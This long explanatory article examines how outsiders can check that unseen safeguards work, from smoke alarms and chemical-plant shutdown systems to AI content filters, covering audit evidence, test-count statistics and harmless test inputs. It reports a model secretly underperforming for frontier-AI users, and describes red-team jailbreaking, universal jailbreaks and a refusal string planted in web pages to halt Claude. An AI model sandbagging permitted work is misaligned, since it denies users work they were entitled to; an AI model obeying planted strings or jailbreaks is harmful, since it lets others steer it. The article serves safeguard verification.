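# Showing outsiders that an unseen safeguard works

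## Why a working safeguard leaves outsiders nothing to see

A safeguard is a measure that should act only when something dangerous happens. Examples include smoke alarms, antivirus programs, the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants, and the measures that stop an artificial intelligence (AI) model from giving harmful answers. Most people who depend on a safeguard are outsiders who do not run it, including users, journalists, researchers, customers, regulators and courts. When the safeguard works, the fire does not spread and the harmful answer does not appear, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the safeguard stopped a danger or no danger arose. Several trades have developed ways around this difficulty, including harmless test inputs, unannounced testers and cryptographic proof.

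A parent who receives no alerts from OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT cannot tell from the silence whether the controls work. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process. A parent links an account to their teenager's, and software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of trained people reviews the situation, and if they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert. If a parent hears nothing for six months, the teenager may never have been in danger. But the software may also have missed a conversation it should have flagged, the reviewers may have judged the distress not acute enough, or the teenager may have used a second, unlinked account. Parents have some reason to worry. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts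 Across 450 Prompts* (2026), testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, though OpenAI disputes this finding.

### Hidden faults

Engineers knew about this problem long before chatbots. A smoke alarm with a dead sensor looks just like a working one until there is smoke, whereas most machines fail in ways people notice, as when a pump stops and the water stops flowing. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 report by the United Airlines engineers Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, recognized only four types of scheduled maintenance task, one of which was looking for failures that had already happened without the crew noticing. According to *Failure Finding*, a 1998 article in the trade magazine Efficient Plant, these hidden failures affect only protective devices and make up as much as 40 percent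 of the ways a complex modern plant can fail. Many maintenance programmes of the time covered fewer than a third of a plant's protective devices. Staff knew about another third but ignored them, and it was not unusual for nobody to know that the remaining third existed.

The chance of a hidden fault grows with time. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, explains why in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. These systems are the sensors, controllers and valves that shut down a process before it becomes dangerous. Their components fail at random. Safe failures may shut the plant down when nothing is wrong, and operators notice those at once. Dangerous failures stop the system from acting when it should, and unless the system's own diagnostics detect them, they stay hidden until a test or an emergency.

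For systems that rarely have to act, HSE expresses reliability as the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system will not work when it is needed. If dangerous faults arise at a constant low rate of λ per year and only a test reveals them, this probability is roughly λt once t years have passed since the last test. Its average over a testing interval of T years is about λT/2. A device that develops such a fault once in fifty years will therefore fail on about 1 percent of demands if it is tested every year, and on about 5 percent if it is tested every five years. As long as no emergency comes, a plant that tests the device every year and one that tests it every five years will have identical safety records.

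Tests should therefore be considerably more frequent than real demands on the device, as HSE advises, so that faults are found in tests rather than in accidents. They also have to cover the whole device. In one HSE example, engineers fully test a system every four years and check only part of it in between. By the end of the four years, the part they skipped accounts for most of the chance of failure. Some parts, such as a canister of explosion-suppressing powder, can't be tested without using them up. A fire alarm is easy to test fully. Efficient Plant advises blowing smoke at the detector to see whether the alarm sounds, which tests everything from the sensor to the siren, as a visual check does not.

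### Misses and false alarms

A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous case that a safeguard lets through, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless case that it blocks. A typical AI filter scores each message by how dangerous it seems and blocks everything above some threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

OpenAI has admitted to both kinds of error. Its *Helping people when they need it most* concedes that some content got through that should have been blocked, usually because the classifier, the program that scores content, had underestimated its severity. OpenAI also wrote that its parental alerts might sometimes go off when there is no real danger, and that it preferred this to staying silent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar choice about cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude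 Mythos 5.1 describes a deliberately wide safety margin against misuse, which also blocks some harmless work.

Outsiders hear far more about a filter's false alarms than about its misses. A programmer whose innocent request is rejected has a reason to complain, but the only witness to a miss may be the person who received the harmful answer, and that person may have wanted it. Public complaints would therefore stop if the filter broke down and let everything through, because there would be no more false alarms.

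Even false alarms can go unnoticed if a safeguard acts without telling the user, because the user cannot tell whether a poor answer comes from a weak model or an active safeguard. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) describes such a case from June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had unannounced restrictions that made it less capable for people working on frontier AI development, for instance on training pipelines or chip designs. The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised within days.

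### The layers around an AI model

An AI model usually has several layers of safeguards, which Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists in their usual order. Developers first train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. They then add filters, which are separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block any they classify as harmful. After release, developers monitor how people use the system. Monitoring accounts can reveal a pattern across many conversations that no single message would show, and it can lead to a human review, as in the parental alerts.

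Companies list somewhat different safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, names model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in a sealed-off computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also counts measures that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, such as filtering the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the strategy of using several safeguards together defence-in-depth. Its purpose is to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails.

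That is sensible protection, but it makes checking harder. Someone who types a dangerous question and gets a refusal learns that the system as a whole worked that time, but not whether the filter behind the model was running. If the model refuses nearly everything it should, the output filter has almost nothing to block and could be broken for months without anyone outside noticing. The fault would surface when somebody talked the model out of refusing. HSE warns of the same problem in chemical plants, where a test of a system with duplicate channels may not reveal every fault.

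### Quiet records, assurances and block counts

Outsiders who can't see a safeguard tend to rely on whatever evidence is available, which is often a lack of incidents. In its system card, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give what its safeguards should block. Strong safeguards would explain the lack of findings, but so would a shortage of skilled attackers or a successful attacker who kept quiet. Anthropic also tested the safeguards' robustness itself and had outsiders test them, and its statement is about as reliable as that testing. A lack of incidents starts to count as evidence once somebody can say how many attempts there were and how hard the attackers tried.

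A company's assurance also can't show outsiders that a safeguard works. In August 2026, OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections" in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Child-safety experts responded that the company must first prove it could be trusted, according to *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026). The experts could doubt the promise without thinking it false, because a careless company with a broken filter can publish the same sentence as an honest company with a working one, and readers can't tell the two apart.

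More disclosure helps only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details of a safeguard are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Companies rarely publish the precise conditions of a test or reveal whether bad results were softened or withheld. A true statement can also become outdated within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have access to non-public information, so the public doesn't have to rely on companies "checking their own homework". Outsiders would still have to trust the auditors, though that requires less trust than relying on the companies themselves.

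When harmful messages are rare, the number of messages a filter blocks is weak evidence that it works. Suppose a filter reads 1,000,000 messages, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest. On average, it blocks 9.5 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the company can report about 1,010 blocks. If the filter stopped catching harmful messages but kept making the same mistakes, the count would fall to about 1,000. A count of that size varies by about 30 in either direction by chance, so nobody watching only the total would notice the failure.

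| Filter, per 1,000,000 messages | Harmful messages sent | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Total blocks | Share of blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.9% |
| Catches nothing, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.2% | 10 | 9.5 | 2,000 | 2,010 | 0.5% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 1,500 | 1,425 | 999 | 2,424 | 59% |

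A doubled count may mean that the filter makes twice as many mistakes, or that far more people are sending harmful messages. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how common harmful messages are, and even the company has trouble measuring that. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or 1.2 million people out of 800 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The share of messages may be quite different. OpenAI cautioned in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can significantly change the numbers it reports.

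### Four claims inside "it works"

Part of the trouble is that "it works" combines four separate claims. Each has a version that applies to a household smoke alarm.

- The safeguard is switched on. The alarm has a battery in it. For a chatbot, the filter is running on this account, in this app, today.
- It catches ordinary dangerous cases. The alarm goes off when there is smoke. The filter blocks harmful requests from people who ask for what they want in plain words.
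- It resists people trying to get past it. A guest who wants to smoke in a hotel room may tie a plastic bag over the detector, and an alarm that responds perfectly to smoke can still fail against the bag. OpenAI says of its own teen protections that people can bypass them if they set out to.
- The version tested is the version in use. The alarm on the ceiling is the model that the laboratory certified, and not a cheaper one in the same casing.

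Each claim about a safeguard needs its own evidence. A single harmless test message that sets off a filter may be enough to show that the filter is on, but showing that it catches 95 percent of dangerous cases takes many more tests. A high score on plainly worded requests is also weak evidence that the filter will stop an attacker who can reword a request a hundred times and needs only one success.

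The claim about versions matters for AI models because a test result applies only to the configuration tested. If the settings change, the old result can be too favorable or too harsh. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with extra safeguards, and Mythos to vetted users with looser ones in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos. When it repeated the test for harmful requests on its own website, where a set of safety instructions accompanies every chat, the model handled them better. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT for Teens is also a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for some accounts, rather than a separate model.

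### What each outsider has to decide

To decide whether to rely on the alert or keep a closer watch in person, a parent needs to know whether the alert is on for their child's account and whether it catches ordinary cases. Resistance to expert attackers matters less, though a teenager may try to avoid the alert. Journalists deciding whether to report that a promised protection fails need a result that others can repeat if the company denies it. Researchers want rates of misses and false alarms that they can compare between systems and over time.

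A business that builds a product on somebody else's model looks at both kinds of error, since every false alarm turns away one of its own customers. It also has to know whether the published tests apply to the configuration it is buying. Insurers and investors, whom Brundage and colleagues also count among the people who need to verify safeguards, have a financial stake in similar questions.

Regulators have to decide whether a company meets a required standard. Where the danger is a biological weapon, the most important claim is that the safeguard resists determined people, because a single success by them could be a disaster. HSE, for example, tells inspectors in its guidance to verify that a plant has applied good practice, including in calculating how often the safeguard would fail and in the tests behind that figure.

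By October 2026 OpenAI faced at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had fed users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide, according to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. A judge in such a case may have to establish what a safeguard did on a particular day, in one person's conversations, with a model the company has since replaced. Tests of the current ChatGPT will not settle that unless somebody can also show what was running at the time.

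## Stating the claim and working out how many tests it needs

A company risks nothing by claiming "our filter blocks dangerous requests", because the claim would be true even of a filter that blocked only two a year. Before outsiders can check a safeguard, somebody has to replace such a claim with one that a test could prove false. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, argues that a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

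### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a company says on its website that its chat app catches dangerous requests. The company first needs to define "dangerous", because otherwise it could excuse any miss by saying that the request wasn't dangerous. It might limit the word to requests for instructions for making explosives. Before testing starts, it would also need rules for borderline cases, such as whether a pupil's question about why fertilizer can explode counts as harmless.

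The claim must also name a product and its users. One model may run in a free app, in a paid service for programmers and inside other companies' products, with different filters in each. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the research organisation GovAI therefore recommends that developers report on their safeguards for each major deployment rather than once per model. The invented company chooses its free app, in English, on default settings, so a test in Portuguese would not show whether its claim is true.

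The company has to define "blocks" and say how often the blocking works. It also has to decide whether its claim is about the filter or the whole system. Outsiders who can only type into the app can test only the whole system, so the company claims that the user gets no usable instructions in at least 99 percent of cases. An app that refused every message would pass that test, so the claim also needs a limit on false alarms, such as 1 in 1,000 harmless chemistry questions.

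The claim also has to say how hard the user tries. The company limits it to plainly worded requests in the first message of a conversation. Finally, it adds an end date and lets the claim lapse early if the model or the filter changes. The claim now reads:

> In our free app, in English and on default settings, at least 99 percent of first requests that plainly ask how to make explosives will get no usable instructions. The app will refuse no more than 1 in 1,000 harmless chemistry questions. This holds from 1 March to 31 May, or until we change the model or the filter.

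This claim is less impressive than the original, but much easier to refute. A tester who sends 500 such requests and gets instructions 20 times has good grounds for calling it false, since the company allowed for about 5 failures. A journalist's screenshot of one failure would disprove a claim to block every request, but it doesn't refute this one, because a single failure is compatible with a rate of 99 percent.

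### The AI Security Institute's five principles

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a procedure for developers who want to show that their safeguards work. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* begins with the requirement, a statement of what the safeguards must do. A typical usage policy forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model, but a company can have such a policy without any safeguard. The institute would have the company write that its safeguards must prevent users from carrying out these attacks, and state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes.

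The developer then lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters, apply to people who already have access to the model. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective. The institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everyone needs to see them.

In the third step, the developer gathers evidence, which can come from expert attackers, existing collections of harmful requests or automated attacks. The institute wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected. In the fourth step, the developer plans how to repeat the assessment, because people keep inventing jailbreaks after a model's release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the requirement. It shows its reasoning to relevant outsiders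 for criticism and, if possible, publishes a version with the sensitive parts removed.

A company could follow all five steps and still set itself an easy requirement, because the institute lets companies decide how strict the requirement is. GovAI still sees no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, or how to strengthen them as models become more capable.

### From test results to a decision

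The institute addressed that gap in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, where it asks what to measure and what result would be good enough for a given level of risk. It answers with a worked example of a safety case, which Britain's Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies this definition to the misuse of AI. A developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous, but once the model is that capable, the developer has to argue from its safeguards.

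*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument from safeguards for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the protected model adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm, which could be measured in deaths per year or in money. The claim covers novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

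Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would ask. A red team, people paid to get past the developer's safeguards, then tries to obtain the answers, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer tells the red team when it would have banned an account but leaves the account open, since constant bans would slow the work and make the results erratic. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

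The developer now has an estimate of E(r), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. Suppose that a novice with an unprotected model would make Q requests a day. Then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice makes the same progress in either case, only later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

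Here p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. If 100 requests take 20 days without safeguards and evasion adds 40, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. Many people who would work on something for 20 days would give up before 60. The model includes this through f(t), the distribution of how long people are willing to work. With a attempts a year and damage D for each success, the yearly risk is

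R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R for the protected model and again for a world without the model. The difference is the harm the model adds. If this difference is above T, the developer does not release the model.

After release, the red team keeps attacking, and it may search the internet or buy jailbreaks on the dark web, as a novice could. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested that deadline in a simulation where the safeguards suddenly collapse because somebody finds a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on nearly any harmful request. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so one month was fast enough. A one-month deadline would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days.

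The formulas are exact, but the number of attempts, the damage from each success and the novices' patience all come from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false and try to err on the side of caution, though too much caution would cause false alarms about safe models. The calculation is still useful to outsiders because they can read through its supporting claims, such as that the red team is more skilled than the average novice and owns no shares in the company, and find any they don't believe.

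### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors had to decide long ago how much to trust different kinds of evidence about safeguards. A company's internal controls, commonly including a rule that a second person must approve each payment, are meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. If the accounts are correct, the controls may have caught every mistake, or nobody may have made one.

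The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, covers such controls in *AS 2201*. The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The column for AI filters below is adapted from the standard.

| Test, weakest first | Approval of payments | AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask staff whether they check payments | Ask engineers whether the filter is running |
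| Observation | Watch someone approve a payment | Watch the filter block a message |
| Inspection | Read the approval records | Read the filter's logs |
| Re-performance | Repeat the check on past payments | Run messages through the filter again |

Asking people about a control is never enough on its own to conclude that the control works. Records can mislead too. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body for the auditing profession, warns that a signature on a review is, alone, little or no evidence that the review was effective. An auditor has to look at what the reviewer investigated and why they reached their conclusion. Similarly, a log with "safe" next to a million messages shows that the filter ran, but not that it works, because a filter that passed everything would produce the same log.

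The PCAOB lets the choice of test depend on whether a control leaves documents, and it gives management's philosophy and operating style as an example of a control that leaves none. For small companies with informal paperwork, it suggests combining questions with observation, existing documents, or re-performance of some controls. So a company that keeps no logs of its filter, perhaps to protect its users' privacy, can still test the filter by having somebody send it new messages.

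Members of the public can usually get the weakest kind of evidence, by asking the company, and the strongest, by sending requests of their own. They can get little in between, because they can't read the logs.

Several of the PCAOB's other rules also apply well to other safeguards. Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control fails than to conclude that it works. They should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. A weakness's seriousness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the control could let an error through, even if it hasn't yet done so. A company therefore can't defend a broken control by showing that its accounts have no errors.

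### The rule of three

Re-performance raises the question of how many tests are enough. Suppose that a tester sends a filter n dangerous requests and it stops them all. If its true miss rate is p, each test has a probability of 1 − p of going well, and n independent tests all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any miss rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

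(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 100 clean tests, the miss rate could still be as high as 3 percent. To lower that bound to 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 clean tests. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 clean tests it gives 15 percent, and the exact figure is 14.

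Their medical example shows how little a short clean record proves. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could still be as high as 1.8 percent, twelve times that of the old one. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent is no worse. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations without a single catastrophic injury to a blood vessel. The upper limit on the true rate ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

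The invented company therefore needs about 300 clean tests to support its 99 percent, and about 3,000 harmless questions without a refusal to support its ceiling on false alarms. It can also allow for a few errors, if it runs more tests:

| Highest error rate claimed | Tests needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 126 |
| 1% | 300 | 474 | 630 |
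| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

The company has to decide how many misses to allow before it starts testing. If it plans for 300 tests with no misses, sees one and then carries on to 474, it gets a second chance to pass that the 5 percent risk of error doesn't account for. Choosing which results to publish is worse. A filter that misses 3 percent of requests will get through 100 tests without a miss about one time in twenty, so a company that runs twenty batches of 100 is more likely than not to have a clean one to publish. Outsiders need to know how many batches the company ran.

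A filter must also be much better than the claim to pass reliably. One that misses 0.5 percent of requests comfortably meets the 99 percent claim, but has only a 22 percent chance of passing 300 tests without a miss. With a true miss rate of 0.1 percent, the chance rises to 74 percent. A failure may therefore mean only that there were too few tests to show how good the filter is, and the company would do better to plan for more tests and allow a few misses.

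The tests must be independent and drawn at random from the kind of request the claim covers. A hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to a hundred. The requests should also be new to the filter, since a filter trained on the test questions will do better on them than on others.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule of three ignores what people already know. Suppose that a doctor expects the new contrast agent to be about as safe as the old one, and is 95 percent sure that its rate is below 0.75 percent. After the 167 patients, that doctor can be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.11 percent, far less than the 1.8 percent the rule gives.

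A cautious estimate of an error rate can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If her parents had taken the rule's upper bound as the false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at under 2 percent. A more realistic estimate of that rate put it at about 5 percent. Someone deciding what to do about a single alert should therefore use the best estimate of the false-positive rate.

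In a dispute between a company and people who distrust it, the rule of three has the advantage that nobody has to agree on prior beliefs. The company's engineers may have excellent reasons to expect a low miss rate, but an outsider who started from their expectations would be relying on the company's word again. The rule's result, 3/n, is only an upper limit on the miss rate. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make such effects look more common than they are.

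### How often to test

Three thousand clean tests on a Monday are no evidence that the filter is still running on Friday. Engineers describe such hidden faults with the formula λT/2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this gives the share of time the safeguard is down. The formula divides by 2 because a fault can arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

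Suppose a filter silently breaks down once a year on average. If the company tests it monthly, each breakdown lasts about half a month before anyone notices, so the filter is not working for about 15 days a year. Weekly tests reduce that to three and a half days, and daily tests to half a day. This calculation is accurate only when breakdowns are rare compared with tests. With one test a year, it estimates that the filter is not working 50 percent of the time, whereas the exact figure is about 37 percent.

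Lundteigen and Rausand also assume that faults arise at a constant rate and that each test leaves the system as good as new. Repair time adds to the time without protection. If the company needs three days to fix the filter, its users spend about three and a half days a year unprotected even with daily tests, and testing every hour would hardly help. The company could avoid this by switching off the risky features until the repair is done. Software tends to break when somebody changes it rather than wearing out like a valve, so the company should test after every update as well as on a schedule.

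In a chemical plant, an emergency may come less than once a year, so a test has a good chance of finding a fault in the safeguard before it is needed. A popular chatbot may get dangerous requests every day. If ten arrive daily, a filter that is dead for 15 days lets about 150 of them reach the model. Daily tests would cut that to about 5. When dangerous requests come this often, tests can't find the fault before one arrives, but they limit how many reach the model.

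A single message a day is enough to show that the filter is on. It will almost never reveal that the catch rate has fallen from 99 to 95 percent, because a filter at 95 percent still stops 19 requests out of 20. To detect that drop, the company needs to test hundreds of requests, perhaps once a month and after each major update. Engineers call the share of hidden faults that a test can find its proof test coverage. *Safety: Understanding SIL, Cpt and PFDavg*, an article on Automation.com, says this measure is often misunderstood or overlooked. In HSE's four-year example, a partial test every three months cuts a valve's average probability of failure from 3.2 to 1.5 percent, but running the same test every hour would only cut it to 1.4 percent.

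### What sampling cannot reach

The number of tests needed grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. The highest of the four reliability levels that industry uses for shutdown systems allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, which would take 30,000 tests without a failure to confirm. Confirming a miss rate of one in a million would take three million. To confirm no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, a tester would have to watch a single system run without fault for 340,000 years.

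Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, wrote that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can do. They thought that showing a system met its requirement was usually harder than making it do so. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such high reliability. When a company says its filter misses one dangerous request in a million, an outsider should ask to see the three million tests needed to support that claim.

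The company may answer that it multiplied two error rates. If the model answers 1 dangerous request in 100 and the filter misses 1 in 100, together they should let through only 1 in 10,000. That is correct if their errors are independent. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect of shared faults on a system that needs two of its three sensors to work. If just 10 percent of faults strike all the sensors at once, those faults account for about 87 percent of the system's chance of failure. An AI model and its filter may well share faults too, for instance if both learned from similar examples and fail to recognise the same slang. The company therefore has to test them together, which still takes 30,000 tests.

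Even a very large sample is weak evidence of how well a safeguard stops people who are trying to get past it, because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose a filter misses one wording in 1,000. A person who asks once has a 0.1 percent chance of success. An attacker who tries 1,000 unrelated wordings has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it and post it online for others. The filter will then miss nearly every request that copies that wording, even though it hasn't changed and the company ran its 3,000 clean tests honestly.

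Clymer and colleagues allow for this by letting their red team look for the easiest requests in the set and take them in any order, and by measuring how long the team needs. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often the safeguard misses requests from ordinary users, who ask for what they want and stop when the app refuses. A claim about attackers has to be about the time, skill and money they need to succeed.

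## Giving the public a harmless test input that must set the safeguard off

Most household smoke alarms have a test button, so their owners can check them without lighting a fire. Software safeguards can similarly have a test input, which is a harmless, publicly known input that sets the safeguard off as a dangerous one would. Anyone can send it without special skill or the company's permission. The best-known example is a small file that makers of antivirus software have treated as a virus since the 1990s.

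### The EICAR file

People who used antivirus software used to ask antivirus researchers for live viruses. According to *Anti Malware Testfile*, by the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), they wanted to check that they had installed the software correctly, rehearse their response to an infection, or show colleagues what an alert looks like. EICAR compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

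Several companies already had harmless test files, but each company's product ignored the others' files. So members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, wrote a common one, which EICAR published. The researchers wanted a file so simple that a helpdesk operator could read it to a caller over the telephone (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010, *Test Files and Product Evaluation*). It consists of 68 capital letters, digits and punctuation marks, and anyone can type it in a text editor. It is also a working program for the old DOS operating system that only prints a line identifying itself as a test file.

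To run the test, a user downloads the file, or types it and saves it. The scanner should raise an alarm and may lock the file away. EICAR also offers the file inside a zip archive, and inside an archive within an archive. If a scanner catches the plain file but misses the doubly zipped one, it is running but doesn't search nested archives. If it misses the plain file, it may be switched off, not monitoring that folder, or not built to support the test. The user may also have typed a zero instead of a capital O as the third character. The Virus Bulletin test lab scans the file as one of its first steps when it sets up a product (Grooten, 2018, *Throwback Thursday*).

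Harley and colleagues say a successful test shows only that the antivirus program is "awake", which is less than many users assume. They wouldn't be surprised if some fake antivirus products recognised the test file too. Scanners recognise the file by its exact sequence of characters, but they find much real malware by its behaviour and other general signs. In 2003 an experimenter changed three letters of the file and found that only three of nine scanners still reacted. The other six were right to ignore it, because it was no longer the test file, though the experimenter thought this showed how crude they were.

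EICAR originally defined its test file as any file that began with the 68-character test string. Somebody then used a virus-building kit to make a worm that began with the same string. The worm never spread among ordinary users, but many products reported it as the harmless test when it first appeared. In 2003 EICAR therefore tightened the definition, so that only blank characters may follow the string and the whole file can't be longer than 128 characters. An AI company would repeat this mistake if it let any message containing a test string skip its other checks.

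It can also be unclear which safeguard reacted. One of the three authors used to get weekly reports from a firm that scanned email for other organisations. The reports listed tens of thousands of copies of the EICAR file. Some of the organisations complained that they couldn't test their own scanners, because the firm's scanner blocked the file before it arrived.

Spam filters have a similar test called GTUBE. Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE* asks developers to add a rule that recognises a 68-byte string in the body of an email. Such a rule may have little to do with how the filter catches real spam. In 2022 Sidney Markowitz, who chaired the SpamAssassin project's management committee, asked the security firm Cloudmark for a better test. He wanted a harmless email to stay in its spam database permanently so that anyone could check that their setup worked, but Cloudmark suggested using GTUBE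 instead.

### Harmless entries on real blocklists

School internet filters in Britain already have the kind of test Markowitz wanted. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) supplies a list of web pages that contain child sexual abuse material, and nobody should test a filter by visiting one of them. Broadcom's *Testing URL for the IWF content-filter database* gives customers a test address to use instead. The charity SWGfL runs a free test for schools, and SWGfL's *TestFiltering+* explains that its partners add the addresses of test pages to the lists. The test covers child sexual abuse and unlawful terrorist content, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Test your school’s online safety filtering with the test filtering tool*.

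If a school's filter blocks these pages, it is probably using the lists. The filter compares each address with the list, so it treats a harmless entry like a real one. SWGfL points out that government guidance recommends the tool for checking whether a filter uses the lists. However, a working filter can appear to fail a test. Smoothwall's *Test blocked and allowed categories* warns that the company's test tool supports only two of its filtering products. On devices that use the others, the tool shows categories as allowed even when the filter blocks them.

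AI filters are harder to test this way because they classify text by its meaning and have no list of forbidden texts to which someone could add a harmless one.

### Claude's refusal string

In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation for software developers included a fixed string that made Claude return a refusal. Developers could use it to test how their programs handled refusals without writing a request that broke Anthropic's rules. Since Claude 4, classifiers have monitored the model's answers as it writes them and can stop one partway through. The developer's program then receives part of an answer and a code that marks the refusal, but no message to show the user. The program must also remove the refused turn from the conversation, or Claude will keep refusing.

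Anthropic offered the string as a test of the developer's software. It did not document whether the classifiers recognised the string or a simpler program caught it first. The string covered only one of three ways a request could fail. The other two were error codes for some invalid inputs and refusals that the model wrote in ordinary text.

Claude also reacted to the string in text it was only reading, and people soon took advantage of this. The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, put the string on every page of a personal website so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read a page from the site. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside HTML tags for computer code. People had earlier abused the EICAR file in a similar way, showing that they could trigger antivirus alerts by adding its string to a blockchain.

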